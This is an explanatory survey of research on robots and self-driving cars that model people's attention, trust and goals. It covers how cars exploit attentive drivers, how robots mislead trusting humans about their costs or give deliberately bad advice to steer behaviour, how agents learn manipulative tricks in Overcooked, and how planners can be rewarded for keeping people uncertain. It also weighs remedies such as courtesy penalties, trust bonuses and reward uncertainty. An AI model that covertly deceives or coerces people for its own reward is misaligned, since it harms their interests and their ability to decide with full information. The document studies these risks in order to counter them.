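RSS needs no reward function and no β, but it still depends on assumptions about people. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), a study of the model's logical foundations, states that the safety proof assumes other vehicles act responsibly. A driver looking at a phone violates that assumption. Suppose the car merges 56.5 metres ahead of this driver and then has to brake at 8 metres per second squared. If the driver holds speed and starts braking within about 1.6 seconds, they stop in time. If they look up after 2.5 seconds, they hit the car at about 12 metres per second. Under RSS, the driver is at fault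 for this crash, not the car.

The fifth rule adds some protection. If another driver fails to respond properly, the car must look for an evasive manoeuvre, assuming that the driver will carry on as before, which is a good prediction for someone on the phone. The car may use the manoeuvre only if this does not break its duties towards anyone else, so a car braking for a queue ahead may have no permitted manoeuvre.

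Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject a stricter rule that lane changes must never affect other drivers, because it would block traffic. They want regulators to set the limits, since each one trades safety against usefulness. A regulator could protect drivers who look away for 2.5 seconds by setting ρ to that value. The required gap would then grow from 56.5 to 109 metres, and in dense traffic a car might wait a very long time for a gap that large.

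## Would knowing people's internal states let a robot exploit them?

Safeguards help when a planner misjudges people, but a planner that judges them correctly can gain at their expense. In the merging example, a car that can tell which drivers are watching the road gains only by merging ahead of them, which leaves each of them 0.7 worse off than if the car had waited. Distracted drivers lose nothing, because the car lets them pass.

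Nobody designed this car to take advantage of careful drivers. It has an ordinary driving reward and an accurate estimate of who will brake.

### Influence, manipulation and exploitation

A robot influences a person whenever its actions change what the person does, but roboticists often use the word more narrowly. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) call a robot's policy influential only if it makes the person behave differently and also raises the robot's own expected reward. Because this definition leaves out the person's reward, it covers both the car that backed up at a four-way stop so that a driver would go first and the car that cut in to slow a driver down.

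Exploitation also requires a loss: the robot gains reward at the person's expense, compared with some stated baseline. Manipulation is harder to pin down. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, compare definitions of it along four axes:

- **Incentive:** influencing the person increases the reward the system receives in training.
- **Intent:** the system behaves as if it were planning how its actions will affect some objective.
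- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- **Harm:** the person is worse off than they would have been without the system's action.

Definitions of manipulation include one by Susser and colleagues, written for people, and one by Kenton and colleagues, written for language models. A third definition, the broadest, counts all intentional influence as manipulation.

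| Definition | Incentive | Intent | Covertness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues | not required | required | required | not required, but the influence must exploit a weakness in how the person decides |
| Kenton and colleagues | the system must benefit | left out | bypassing the person's reasoning counts as a harm | required |
| All intentional influence | not required | required | not required | not required |

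The broadest definition of manipulation is easy to apply but covers too much. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a teaching program that chooses the order of maths exercises, and whose purpose is to change what students believe. They think manipulation probably has to be covert. Influence that a person knows about is, in their terms, persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion if not. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which concerns language models, likewise defines manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. But *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) warns that covertness is only a proxy, and that relying on it sometimes backfires.

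The merging car has an incentive to make the driver brake, because the braking raises its reward. It also has intent under one definition that Carroll and colleagues cite, which requires that the system had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The car could have waited, can detect the braking, predicted it, and gains 1 in reward.

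The merge is hardly covert, though. The driver sees the car move into the lane, and braking is the only acceptable option left. This matches the paper's definition of coercion, which is limiting someone's acceptable choices to one. But the driver can't see why the car let the previous driver pass and then merged ahead of them. If drivers knew that the car merges ahead of people who are watching the road, some might pretend to be distracted.

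### Why better predictions favour the robot

With the driver's internal state written out, the best-response planner chooses

u_R = the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, BR(u_R, θ_H))

The planner uses the driver's reward R_H only inside BR, to predict what the driver will do, and gives it no separate weight. This does no harm if the robot and the person have the same reward, as in the study of robots handing people objects. If their rewards differ, the planner selects whichever influence on the person gives the robot the most reward, whether or not it is good for the person.

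Knowing θ_H gives the planner more to select from. A planner that knows each person's state can choose a different action for each, while one that does not has to choose a single action for everyone:

average over θ_H of (highest R_R for that θ_H) ≥ highest (average of R_R over θ_H)

The robot can therefore expect to do at least as well with the knowledge as without it, if people don't respond differently because the robot has it. No such inequality holds for R_H, so the person may gain or lose.

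In the merging example, knowing people's internal states can help or harm other drivers. Suppose again that attentive drivers always brake and distracted drivers never do. A car that cannot tell them apart merges if fewer than 1 in 11 drivers are distracted and waits otherwise.

| Distracted drivers | What the car knows | What the car does | Car's average reward | Attentive driver gets | Distracted driver gets |
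|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | only the percentage | merges every time | 0.45 | −0.2 | −10 |
| 5% | who is distracted | merges ahead of attentive drivers | 0.95 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| 20% | only the percentage | always waits | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20% | who is distracted | merges ahead of attentive drivers | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.5 |

When 5 percent of drivers are distracted, knowing which ones they are lets the car prevent every collision without leaving attentive drivers worse off, since it would have merged ahead of them anyway. When 20 percent are distracted, the same knowledge leaves each attentive driver 0.7 worse off and doesn't benefit distracted drivers. The informed car behaves the same way in both cases. Whether it exploits anyone by using this knowledge depends on what it would have done otherwise, so a claim of exploitation means little without that baseline.

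Carroll and colleagues note that limited data, too little training or a poor search can prevent a system from acting on an incentive to influence people. They add that planning over a longer period creates more opportunities for influence. A car that plans five seconds ahead can make a driver brake, but it has no incentive to teach that driver to be timid, because the benefit would come long after its plan ends.

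Influence that costs one driver something can also benefit others. Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues (2018), in *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People*, point out that the best-response planner can "implicitly manipulate" a driver, and they want to use this to fit more traffic onto a road. Self-driving cars can follow each other more closely than people can follow anyone. If α is the share of self-driving cars in a lane, h the normal gap, g the short gap between two self-driving cars and L the length of a car, the average space per vehicle is

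α² × g + (1 − α²) × h + L if the vehicles are in random order

α × g + (1 − α) × h + L if all the self-driving cars are next to each other

Suppose half the cars drive themselves, cars are 5 metres long, and the gaps are 30 and 10 metres. Each vehicle then needs 30 metres in random order and 25 metres in the better order, so the lane holds 20 percent more traffic. To reach that order, self-driving cars have to get people to move, for example by slowing down in front of an impatient driver until the driver changes lanes. That driver loses some time at first but may gain more from the road's greater capacity. The formula counts only vehicles, so we can't use it to tell whether the driver gains overall. Lazar and colleagues demonstrated the method only in simulation.

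### Misleading a person who trusts the robot

A driver who brakes for a merging car has understood the situation correctly. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) instead studies a robot that gains by giving people a false impression. The robot knows the person's goal, but the person has to infer the robot's goal from its actions.

In their main example, a robot and a human set a table in two rounds. In each round, either of them can bring up to two plates, but they cannot both carry plates in the same round. Both want as many plates on the table as possible, and each would rather the other did the work:

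R_r = plates on the table − θ_r × (sum over rounds of the robot's plates²)

R_h = plates on the table − θ_h × (sum over rounds of the human's plates²)

Here θ_r is 0.2 and θ_h is 0.25. Bringing a second plate in the same round adds 1 to the reward and raises the cost from θ to 4θ, so it is worthwhile if θ is below 1/3. Either would therefore bring two plates in a round if the other brought none. Losey and Sadigh assume that if the human knew the robot's costs, the robot would do all the carrying. It would bring four plates and get 4 − 0.2 × 8 = 2.4, and the human would get 4.

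But the human does not know θ_r. If the robot brings only one plate in the first round, a trusting human assumes that the robot is acting as it would if the human knew θ_r. Such a robot brings a single plate only if θ_r is between 1/3 and 1, so the human concludes that carrying is hard for the robot and brings two plates in the second round, while the robot brings none.

A rational human, by contrast, allows that the robot may be trying to mislead them. Whether this helps depends on the human's prior beliefs. Every θ_r from 0 to 1.5 is equally likely under the uniform prior, but low values are much more likely under the Boltzmann prior, so a human with that prior starts out fairly sure that carrying is easy for the robot.

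| Human | Prior | Human's average estimate of θ_r | Plates brought by robot | Plates brought by human | Robot's reward | Human's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows θ_r | none needed | 0.2 | 4 | 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Trusting | uniform | 0.67 | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Rational | uniform | 0.57 | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Trusting | Boltzmann | 0.43 | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Rational | Boltzmann | 0.22 | 4 | 0 | 2.4 | 4 |

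With the Boltzmann prior, the human loses half their reward by trusting the robot. The rational human's estimate of θ_r stays below 1/3, so bringing one plate would not persuade them to help, and the robot carries everything. With the uniform prior, the rational human does no better than the trusting one. They realise that any robot with θ_r between 1/7 and 1 would bring a single plate, but the average of that range is 4/7, so they still conclude that the robot probably finds carrying hard. Suspicion therefore helps the human here only when they already have a good idea of what the robot can do.

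The deception is also wasteful, since the robot gains 0.4, the human loses 2, and the table ends up with three plates instead of four. But the outcome depends on a tie. In the second round, a human who expects the robot to bring one more plate gets 1 either by leaving it to the robot or by bringing two plates themselves (2 − 0.25 × 4). The human steps in because Losey and Sadigh assume that both sides settle on the same equilibrium, which they acknowledge is not true in general.

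Misleading someone doesn't always make them worse off. In a simulation by Losey and Sadigh, a robot and a human pushed a table towards a goal one metre away, and each tried to save effort. A robot that modelled the human as trusting began by pulling the table away from the goal. The simulated human inferred that the robot put a high priority on saving its own effort, and took over most of the pushing. Both ended up better off than when the robot behaved as if the human already knew its objective.

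The human's initial belief may be part of the explanation. On average, the robot's true effort parameter was 5, and the human's first estimate of it was about 0.1. The human expected far more help than the robot was going to give, so at first, a higher estimate was more accurate. The strategy also depended on the human drawing the intended conclusion, and with simulated humans who never updated their estimate, the robot could do worse than robots that pushed straight towards the goal.

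Losey and Sadigh then tested a similar strategy on ten volunteers, who used a keyboard to move a cart and balance a pole on it. A virtual robot also pushed the cart. In one condition it always helped to balance the pole, and in the other it began by tipping the pole over to get the person more involved. Participants did five trials in each condition.

The pole stayed upright for less of the time when the robot began by tipping it (p < 0.05), and participants spent more of the time controlling the cart (p < 0.001). They also filled in a survey with answers from 1 to 7:

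| Survey topic | Robot that always helped | Robot that first tipped the pole |
|---|---|---|
| I could tell what the robot wanted | 5.45 | 5.05 |
| The robot wanted to keep the pole upright | 5.60 | 3.45 |
| I adapted to the robot | 3.75 | 5.1 |

The difference in the first row was not statistically significant. People felt they understood both robots about equally well, but they were wrong about the second, whose goal was in fact to keep the pole upright. Asking people whether a robot has misled them will not reveal that it has if they believe they understood it.

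The researchers wrote the tipping strategy by hand, inspired by the trusting model. The study is therefore evidence that people can be misled in this way, but not that a planner would find such a strategy itself with real people. The purpose was also benign. Robots used in rehabilitation can help so much that patients stop making an effort, and Losey and Sadigh suggest that a robot that sometimes holds back could prevent this.

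### Bad advice in the person's interest

The plate-carrying robot misleads the human to reduce its own work. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, by Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), shows that a robot can have an incentive to mislead someone even if they share a goal.

In a simulation by Guo and colleagues, a person and a robot search 15 sites in a town for threats. The robot scans each site first and advises the person whether to put on heavy protective gear. The gear protects the person but takes time. With the weights that Guo and colleagues chose for injury and time, the gear is worth wearing if the chance of a threat is above about 47 percent. The robot's reward is the team's reward, which counts the person's injuries and the time spent.

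The model of trust keeps two running totals, s for good experiences and f for bad ones:

trust = s / (s + f)

Correct advice adds 10 to s, and incorrect advice adds 20 to f. The person follows the robot's advice with a probability equal to their trust. Guo and colleagues compare two assumptions about what the person does otherwise. In the disuse model, the person ignores the robot and relies on their own judgement. In the reverse psychology model, they do the opposite of what the robot advises.

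Suppose s is 50 and f is 100, so that trust is 1/3, and the robot's scan suggests a threat. A person who fits the reverse psychology model puts on the gear with probability 1/3 if the robot honestly recommends it and 2/3 if the robot advises against it, so bad advice is twice as likely to protect them. Once the threat turns up, the bad advice also makes the robot look incompetent. This lowers trust to 50/170, or 0.29, and makes bad advice work even better at the next site.

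The planner found this strategy without any instruction to deceive. It gave bad advice even when trust was slightly above one half. Failures change trust faster than successes do, so it could reach very low trust sooner than very high trust. It never used the strategy under the disuse model, because bad advice cannot steer a person who ignores the robot.

The table gives results for a robot with accurate sensors and a person whose trust starts at 0.33, averaged over 10,000 simulated missions. Rewards closer to zero are better.

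| What the robot assumes a distrustful person does | What the person does | Team's reward | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opposite | The opposite | −768 | 0.22 |
| Uses their own judgement | The opposite | −878 | 0.48 |
| The opposite | Uses their own judgement | −809 | 0.22 |
| Uses their own judgement | Uses their own judgement | −711 | 0.48 |

If people did the opposite of what they were told, manipulating them would improve the result by 110. The influence would be covert and deliberate, but it would leave the person better off in terms of the mission, so it would be manipulation without exploitation. It would harm them only if being lied to, or losing a robot they could otherwise have relied on, also counts as harm. If people instead use their own judgement, the robot's mistaken assumption makes the result 98 worse and ruins their trust by the end of the mission without any benefit.

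Psychologists have reported reverse psychology between people, but Guo and colleagues did not test whether anyone treats a robot this way. They think the manipulation is harmful in the long run because people may stop using the robot, and they suggest rewarding the robot for gaining trust.

The simulated planner of Chen and colleagues dropped bottles on purpose so that the person would not let it handle the glass. Its reason to deceive was similar, since neither robot could tell the person what it knew. If the planner could have said "I am likely to drop the glass" and been believed, it would not have needed to drop the bottles.

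### Learning to influence without a model of the person's goals

All these planners start from an explicit model of what the person wants or how they form beliefs. A robot without such a model could still exploit people, because it can learn from experience which actions change their behaviour.

*Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that meets the same partner repeatedly. One neural network, the encoder, turns the record of the last meeting into a short list of numbers, z, which represents the strategy the partner will use next. A second network uses z to predict the next meeting. Training adjusts both networks together until the predictions are accurate. Nobody tells the robot what the numbers mean or what the partner's reward is.

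The robot then learns actions that maximise its reward over all future meetings:

total reward = sum over meetings i of γ^i × (robot's reward in meeting i, given the partner's strategy z_i)

The discount factor γ is below 1, so later meetings count for less. Because the robot's behaviour in one meeting affects z in the next, the robot can increase its total reward by steering its partner towards strategies that suit the robot, even though the reward contains no term for influence.

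In the physical experiment, two robot arms played air hockey. The attacking arm aimed away from wherever the other had last blocked, and the defending arm learned to block in places that steered the next shot to where the defender could block best. Xie and colleagues also imagine a car whose goal is to slow a speeding commuter it meets every day. It would first drive in a way that wins the driver's trust, then use that trust to slow them near roadworks. A planner that considers one merge at a time would not account for the later benefit of building trust. But the air hockey opponent was a machine that followed a simple rule, and people are harder to predict.

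*Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) tested an agent that had learned to influence people in the cooking game Overcooked. The agent learned only from recordings of people playing with each other. In one version of the task, a soup earned double if the human player delivered it, and the agent learned to put a plate on the counter next to the person. In one game, the person then dropped the onion they were carrying and served the soup.

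Nobody in the recordings had used this trick. The recordings showed some people putting plates down by mistake and others picking up plates that happened to be close, and the learning method combined the two behaviours. Removing examples of manipulation from a robot's training data would therefore not guarantee that it never learns to manipulate.

In another version, tomato soups earned double. The agent estimated the person's current strategy and stood in their way if they seemed to be heading for onions. Once they switched to tomatoes, it went back to cooking. Blocking the onions is closer to coercion than placing a plate within reach, because it takes an option away rather than making one more attractive.

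Ten people played with the agents, for 30 games per method in each kitchen. The agents that learned to influence their partners scored higher than agents that imitated human players. When Hong and colleagues replaced the person with a program that always fetched onions, all the agents scored about the same in the tomato task. The advantage therefore came from changing what people did, not from better cooking.

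Both players shared the score, so the influence helped them both. But the learning method would work the same way with a reward that only the agent received. Hong and colleagues call influence a "double-edged sword" because an agent that is wrong about what people value will steer them towards the wrong goal, even if its designers intended it to share the person's reward. For example, a planner that mistakes inattention for indifference to crashing, as in the earlier example of drivers looking at their phones, could optimise for a preference the driver does not have.

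### Does the influence last?

People notice when someone repeatedly takes advantage of them, which may limit how much a robot can gain. Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* with a car that used the best-response model. The car tried to slow human drivers down, because its reward was the negative of the driver's speed, with a penalty for collisions. The drivers earned points for making progress.

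Each participant met the car 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. Ten people drove in a simulator, and 45 others watched the start of each encounter online and chose whether to yield or pass. In the last encounter, the online participants passed the car significantly more often than in the first (p < 0.001), and the people in the simulator got significantly further along the road (p < 0.001). The simulator group had practised without the car until they drove at an expert level, so they were probably learning about the car and not just how to drive. Only the online roundabout showed no significant change, because people there had rarely yielded even at the start.

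This is good evidence that people learn to resist a planner that always uses the same trick, at least when they meet it many times in a row and lose only points in a crash. On a real road, a driver may never knowingly meet the same car twice. But all the cars in a robotaxi fleet can run the same planner, so what a driver learns from one car would apply to the others. Whether drivers learn quickly enough to matter would depend on how common the cars are and how easily people recognise them.

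The planner can adapt as well. Sagheb and colleagues propose making the robot harder to predict. One of their methods rewards it for keeping the person unsure of its goals:

R_R = (sum over t of r_R) + λ × H(b_next)

Here b_next is the person's belief, at the next meeting, about whether the robot wants to avoid a collision, H is the entropy of that belief, and λ sets how much the robot values the person's uncertainty. This robot earns reward for making people more uncertain about it, whereas the car that probed drivers' attention earned reward for reducing its own uncertainty about them. The robot therefore has a direct incentive to be covert, so an attempt to preserve its ordinary influence turns that influence into something much closer to manipulation.

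In the 2025 paper, Sagheb and colleagues tested this idea with 11 people who walked back and forth across a room while a drone crossed their path. The standard drone always backed off when a person came within a fixed distance. The unpredictable one switched at random between a shorter and a longer distance. Over 25 crossings with each drone, the unpredictable one spent significantly less time backing off (p < 0.001). That time also depends on the distance the drone uses, so it is an imperfect measure of how often people gave way. The standard drone backed off for longer in the last eight crossings than in the first eight, but the difference was not significant.

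A larger test used a car whose planner predicts how a driver's way of responding will change from one meeting to the next. The planner treats the way of responding as a hidden state and keeps updating its estimate of it, much as other planners do for driving style. Twenty people drove alongside this car, the standard best-response car, and a version of the standard car with random noise added to its movements. They met each car 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection.

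All three cars influenced people at first, but only the one that modelled adaptation kept doing so. People made significantly less progress with it than with either of the others, and the car earned more reward. People also found it harder to predict and reported changing their own driving more. Noise did not have the same effect, so erratic driving alone was not enough to keep influencing people.

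The car's reward falls as the driver goes faster, while the driver's score rises, so this comes close to lasting exploitation. The driver's loss was partly offset by fewer collisions at the intersection, which benefited both sides. Sagheb and colleagues present the method as a way to make aggressive drivers slow down, which may be good when the driver is speeding. But the planner cannot distinguish a dangerous driver from one in a hurry, because its reward penalises all speed equally.

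### Helping requires the same knowledge

A robot that knows nothing about people's internal states could not exploit them in the ways described here, but it could not help them much either. A rehabilitation robot has to judge how much effort a patient is making before it can decide to hold back. If engineers removed the merging car's estimate of attention when 5 percent of drivers are distracted, the car would again collide with every distracted driver.

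This is a good argument against banning such estimates, but it doesn't show that they are harmless. The same estimate can protect one driver and leave another worse off by 0.7, depending on the robot's reward. An engineer can't prove that the estimate is harmless by showing that it is accurate or prevents crashes.

It is also unclear how often this happens outside research. The robots in these experiments worked in simulators, games and laboratories, most of them with 20 people or fewer, and researchers gave several of them goals that conflicted with people's. Evidence from other kinds of AI is somewhat closer to everyday use. Carroll and colleagues note that social media companies had to rank angry posts and clickbait lower, which they consider some evidence that real recommender systems may have learned manipulative behaviour, although the way users share posts could also explain it. *DISARM-ing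 the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports that recent work found that AI agents with hidden incentives measurably shifted people's beliefs in conversations about everyday advice, at least in the short term.

Exploitation by a self-driving car would be hard to detect from outside. Carroll and colleagues note that outside researchers rarely get access to commercial recommender systems, and that companies have little reason to publish evidence of manipulation. Similar obstacles could arise with robotaxis. A bystander can see a car merge and a driver brake, but the same thing happens when a person merges assertively. To show that the car exploited the driver, an investigator would have to know what the planner had inferred about that driver and what it would have done without that inference. The inference might be in the company's logs, but the investigator would need the planner to be rerun without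 it to see how the car would have behaved.

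## What would stop a robot from exploiting the people it models?

The merging car lowers each attentive driver's reward by 0.7 because its planner uses that reward only to predict what the driver will do. The most direct remedy is to add a penalty for that loss to the car's own reward. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) proposed this in *Courteous Autonomous Cars* after noticing that planners which model drivers' reactions had begun to cut people off. They argue that what the reward includes matters more as planners get better at maximising it.

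### Charging the car for inconvenience

Sun and colleagues work with costs. In terms of rewards, their planner maximises

R_R − λ × max(0, baseline R_H − R_H under the car's plan)

The baseline is the best result the driver could have had in some alternative situation, and λ is the courtesy weight. The car incurs a penalty for leaving the driver worse off than the baseline but gets no reward for leaving them better off.

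In the merging example, the baseline is 0.5 and a merge leaves the driver with −0.2, a drop of 0.7. Merging is therefore worth 1 − 0.7λ to the car. Waiting is still worth 0, so the car waits if λ is above about 1.43.

Sun and colleagues compare three baselines. In a simple lane change all three give the same result, because the driver would have passed undisturbed in each. They differ when a person wants to turn right into the path of a self-driving car that is coming from the left:

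| Baseline | Driver's best option in the baseline | What the courteous car does |
|---|---|---|
| The car is not on the road | Turn at once | Slows down and lets the driver go first |
| The car does all it can to help the driver | Turn at once | Slows down and lets the driver go first |
| The car carries on as before | Slow down | Goes first |

The third baseline, the car's previous action, is the fairest to the car's passenger, but the planner updates it at every step. Once the car has started to cut in, the formula compares it with a car that keeps cutting in, so much of the penalty could disappear just as the other driver has to brake.

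In simulated lane changes, a higher courtesy weight made the car leave a larger gap, and the driver behind braked less or not at all. If that driver was approaching faster, the courteous car merged behind them. In another simulation, an obstacle forced the car to use the oncoming lane while a second car followed it. With a high enough courtesy weight, the car first backed up and blocked the car behind until the oncoming driver had passed. The planner's courtesy term covered only the oncoming driver, so it did not count the delay to the car behind.

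Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the weight λ is hard to set and that a car can't easily be courteous to everyone. If a merge reduced two drivers' rewards by 0.7 each and the planner counted both, the car would wait at any λ above 0.71. The threshold would be the same if the planner counted only one driver but doubled the scale of that driver's rewards, which the driver's choices do not reveal.

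One way to choose λ is to learn it from human driving. Sun and colleagues took 153 lane changes recorded on Interstate 80 in California and learned reward functions from 100 of them, with and without the courtesy term. On the other 53, the reward functions with the courtesy term produced paths that were closer to the human ones and left more room for the driver behind. This suggests that human drivers are somewhat courteous, but Sun and colleagues warn that a model of how people drive may not be what a car should optimise.

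Courtesy could also protect distracted drivers. A collision leaves the driver 10.5 below the baseline. At a λ of 1, a planner that averaged over the driver's possible responses would therefore merge only if the chance of distraction was below 1.4 percent, compared with 9 percent without courtesy. The planner that Sun and colleagues tested doesn't protect distracted drivers in this way, because it uses only the driver's best response and so predicts that the driver will brake.

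### Giving weight to other people's rewards

A designer can also set the car's own social value orientation, the angle φ that other planners estimate for human drivers. In the merging example, the car waits if φ is above about 55°, which is equivalent to a courtesy weight of 1.43. At 45°, where the driver's reward counts as much as the car's, the car still merges, because the two rewards add up to 0.8 if it merges and 0.5 if it waits. For a fixed baseline, setting φ and setting a courtesy weight can lead to different plans only if some plan would leave the driver better off than the baseline. A car with a positive φ may then give up some of its own reward to help the driver, whereas the courtesy term doesn't reward help beyond the baseline.

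*Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021) applies the idea to a group of connected self-driving cars that must open a gap for a merging vehicle. Each car's reward has separate terms for its own driving, for other self-driving cars and for human drivers, and gives nearby drivers more weight. The planner measures a person's interest by something visible, such as speed, so it does not have to estimate how selfish each driver is. *Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles that Sympathize with Human Drivers* (2021) reports that simulated merges were safer with this kind of reward than when cars were rewarded only for their own driving.

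A robot with such a reward can still influence people. In the 2021 work on social coordination, the cars are meant to change what human drivers do for the benefit of the group. When a planner adds up rewards, one driver's gain can offset another's loss, and a driver whom the cars repeatedly slow down may never share in that gain.

A car whose objective leaves out other people can harm them even if it has no model of them to exploit. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) describes self-driving cars that stopped where they were during a power outage, so human drivers had to swerve around them. The cars' fallback rules gave priority to the vehicle's own risk and did not account for how people nearby would have to adjust.

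### Rewarding the robot for gaining trust

The robot that advised people on protective gear needed a different correction, because it shared the person's reward and still misled them. Guo and colleagues added a bonus for gaining trust:

reward at site k = mission reward + λ(k) if the robot's advice proves correct

They set λ(k) to 80 / (1 + exp(0.5k)), which falls from about 30 at the first site to 0.04 at the fifteenth. Early in the mission, the robot now usually loses the bonus if it gives bad advice. With several sites still to search, it gave honest advice in most situations, even when trust was slightly below one half. At the last site it went back to manipulation, since the bonus was close to zero and trust could not help at any later site.

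With accurate sensors and people who did the opposite of what a distrusted robot advised, the bonus barely changed the team's reward if trust started at 0.67 (from −798 to −801). If trust started at 0.33, the reward fell from −768 to −833. Final trust in that case averaged 0.35 with the bonus, compared with 0.22 for the manipulative robot and 0.48 for a robot with no incentive to manipulate. The bonus therefore seems to have reduced bad advice without eliminating it.

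The bonus also limits the damage if reverse psychology is the wrong model of people. When people with low initial trust actually relied on their own judgement, the bonus raised the team's reward from −809 to −763. A robot that assumed from the start that people would rely on their own judgement needed no bonus.

All these results come from simulation and depend on repeated meetings. A car merging ahead of a stranger is like the robot at the last site, because it has no later meeting in which it would need the person's trust. The robot in this simulation could gain trust only by being right, but a car might gain trust by driving considerately and then exploit it, like the car that Xie and colleagues imagined slowing down a commuter.

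### Making the robot unsure of its objective

Courtesy weights and trust bonuses work only if a designer writes down the right reward. Dragan argues that people are bad at writing reward functions, and that a robot should treat its own as unknown and try to learn what people want. The planner keeps a probability distribution over θ_R, the parameters of the robot's reward function, and updates it from corrections, orders and comparisons between options. It treats even the reward function the designer wrote only as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind.

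Dragan reports a proof by her group that a robot has a positive incentive to accept orders if it treats them as information about its objective. For example, a robot might think a plan is equally likely to be worth 1 or −2 to the person it serves. Carrying out the plan is worth −0.5 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot proposes the plan and the person stops it whenever it is bad, the average is 0.5, so the robot does best by leaving the person in control. In this example, the incentive disappears if the robot is certain of its reward, or if the person decides by tossing a coin, which lowers the average to −0.25.

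This helps when a robot serves one person, but a car also affects strangers. Dragan points out that a car shares its passenger's objective and sometimes competes with other drivers. The passenger could cancel a merge but has little reason to if the driver behind is going to brake. That driver, who does have a reason to object, cannot give the car orders. Their braking is evidence about R_H, which the planner uses to predict them, but not about R_R. A car that learned exactly what a passenger in a hurry wanted might therefore exploit other drivers more.

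Someone still has to decide how much weight a car should give to the interests of people outside it. Sun and colleagues suggest that designers could make cars more courteous than human drivers, particularly when nobody is on board, but this avoids the conflict between passengers and other road users only while the car is empty.

### Making the robot's intentions readable

Dragan's group also changed the planner so that people would draw correct conclusions about the robot:

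chosen u_R = the u_R that maximises the person's belief in the true θ_R

When a robot arm reaching for the right-hand object exaggerated its movement to the right, participants inferred its goal sooner. The group applied the same method to a car whose reward put efficiency above safety. The car conveyed this priority best by merging close in front of another car.

This objective is the opposite of the one Sagheb and colleagues proposed, which rewarded a robot for keeping people unsure of its goals. It would discourage covert influence, such as bringing one plate to look less capable. But a car that makes its intentions clear can be just as coercive, because a driver who knows it is about to cut in still has to brake.

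### Limiting what the car may infer

Banning attention estimates would stop a car from picking out attentive drivers to merge ahead of, but it would also bring back the collisions those estimates prevent. European vehicle rules require a similar estimate of the car's own driver. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, they mandate advanced distraction-warning systems from July 2026.

A narrower rule would let the planner use the estimate to cancel a merge that the car would otherwise make, but never to justify one that it would otherwise avoid. With 5 percent of drivers distracted, the car would still let every distracted driver pass, and attentive drivers would be no worse off than without the estimate. With 20 percent distracted, the car would wait for everyone, as it would without the estimate, and give up the 0.8 per encounter that it could have gained by singling out attentive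 drivers. In dense traffic, the car could wait a long time.

The rule also requires an estimate that engineers can separate from the rest of the planner. A network trained on recorded traffic may respond to signs of inattention without an output labelled "attention". The encoder that Xie and colleagues trained produced numbers whose meaning nobody had specified.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) makes the related argument that most systems that interact with people will affect their preferences, whether or not anyone intends it, and that designers need to model this influence in order to limit it. The paper compares leaving it out of the model to "fairness through unawareness", the practice of removing a trait such as race from a system's data in the hope of preventing discrimination.

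### When the robot changes what people want

Courtesy compares two values of R_H, and so far the car's actions have not changed R_H itself. Suppose that repeated merges teach a driver to leave a large gap, until braking for the car is worth 0.3 to them instead of −0.2. A merge then lowers the driver's reward by only 0.2. For a car with a courtesy weight of 2, merging is now worth 0.6 instead of −0.4, so it merges where it would previously have waited.

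If ten merges were enough to change the driver, a planner that looked far enough ahead would accept a loss of 4 and recover it within seven more encounters. The courtesy term would then reward the car for making people easier to inconvenience.

Carroll and colleagues study this problem by letting θ_H change with the system's actions. They define influence as any difference from how the person's reward function would have developed if the system had done nothing. They then compare eight objectives, which differ in whose judgement counts:

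| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Can reward changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections to being changed |
| The person's at the start | Can lock in early preferences or leave the person unhappy later |
| The person's as it would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on that development |
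| The person's at each moment, with a ban on changing how it develops | Often allows almost nothing except inaction |
| The person's now, looking one step ahead | Some influence pays off immediately |
| A set of preferences that designers consider correct | Someone has to choose it |
| That of every self the person could become, none of whom may do worse than under inaction | Often allows only inaction |

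Shortening the planner's horizon removes the incentive to train drivers over weeks, but the car can still benefit from influencing a driver in a single merge. A short horizon can also leave out the later drawbacks of influencing people. Clickbait, for example, raises a website's engagement now but loses its users' trust later, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Only a planner that plans beyond the current encounter would account for drivers learning to resist the car, as they did in the studies by Sagheb and colleagues.

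The last objective in the table gives the clearest protection. Both the original driver and the changed one do best if the car waits, so the car must not merge. But doing nothing has no obvious meaning for a moving car, since holding back on a slip road delays whoever is behind. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction can be hard to define and recommend extra caution when it is. They use small invented problems in which everyone's preferences are known. They conclude that designers may have to choose between being too cautious and judging which influence is acceptable.

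### What European law covers

Developers don't have to adopt these remedies, but some manipulation is illegal. *Article 5* of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the harm is significant and has happened or is likely, a condition already in the draft summarised in Taylor Wessing's *AI Act* (2023). It can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. A second ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, but not those due to looking at a phone.

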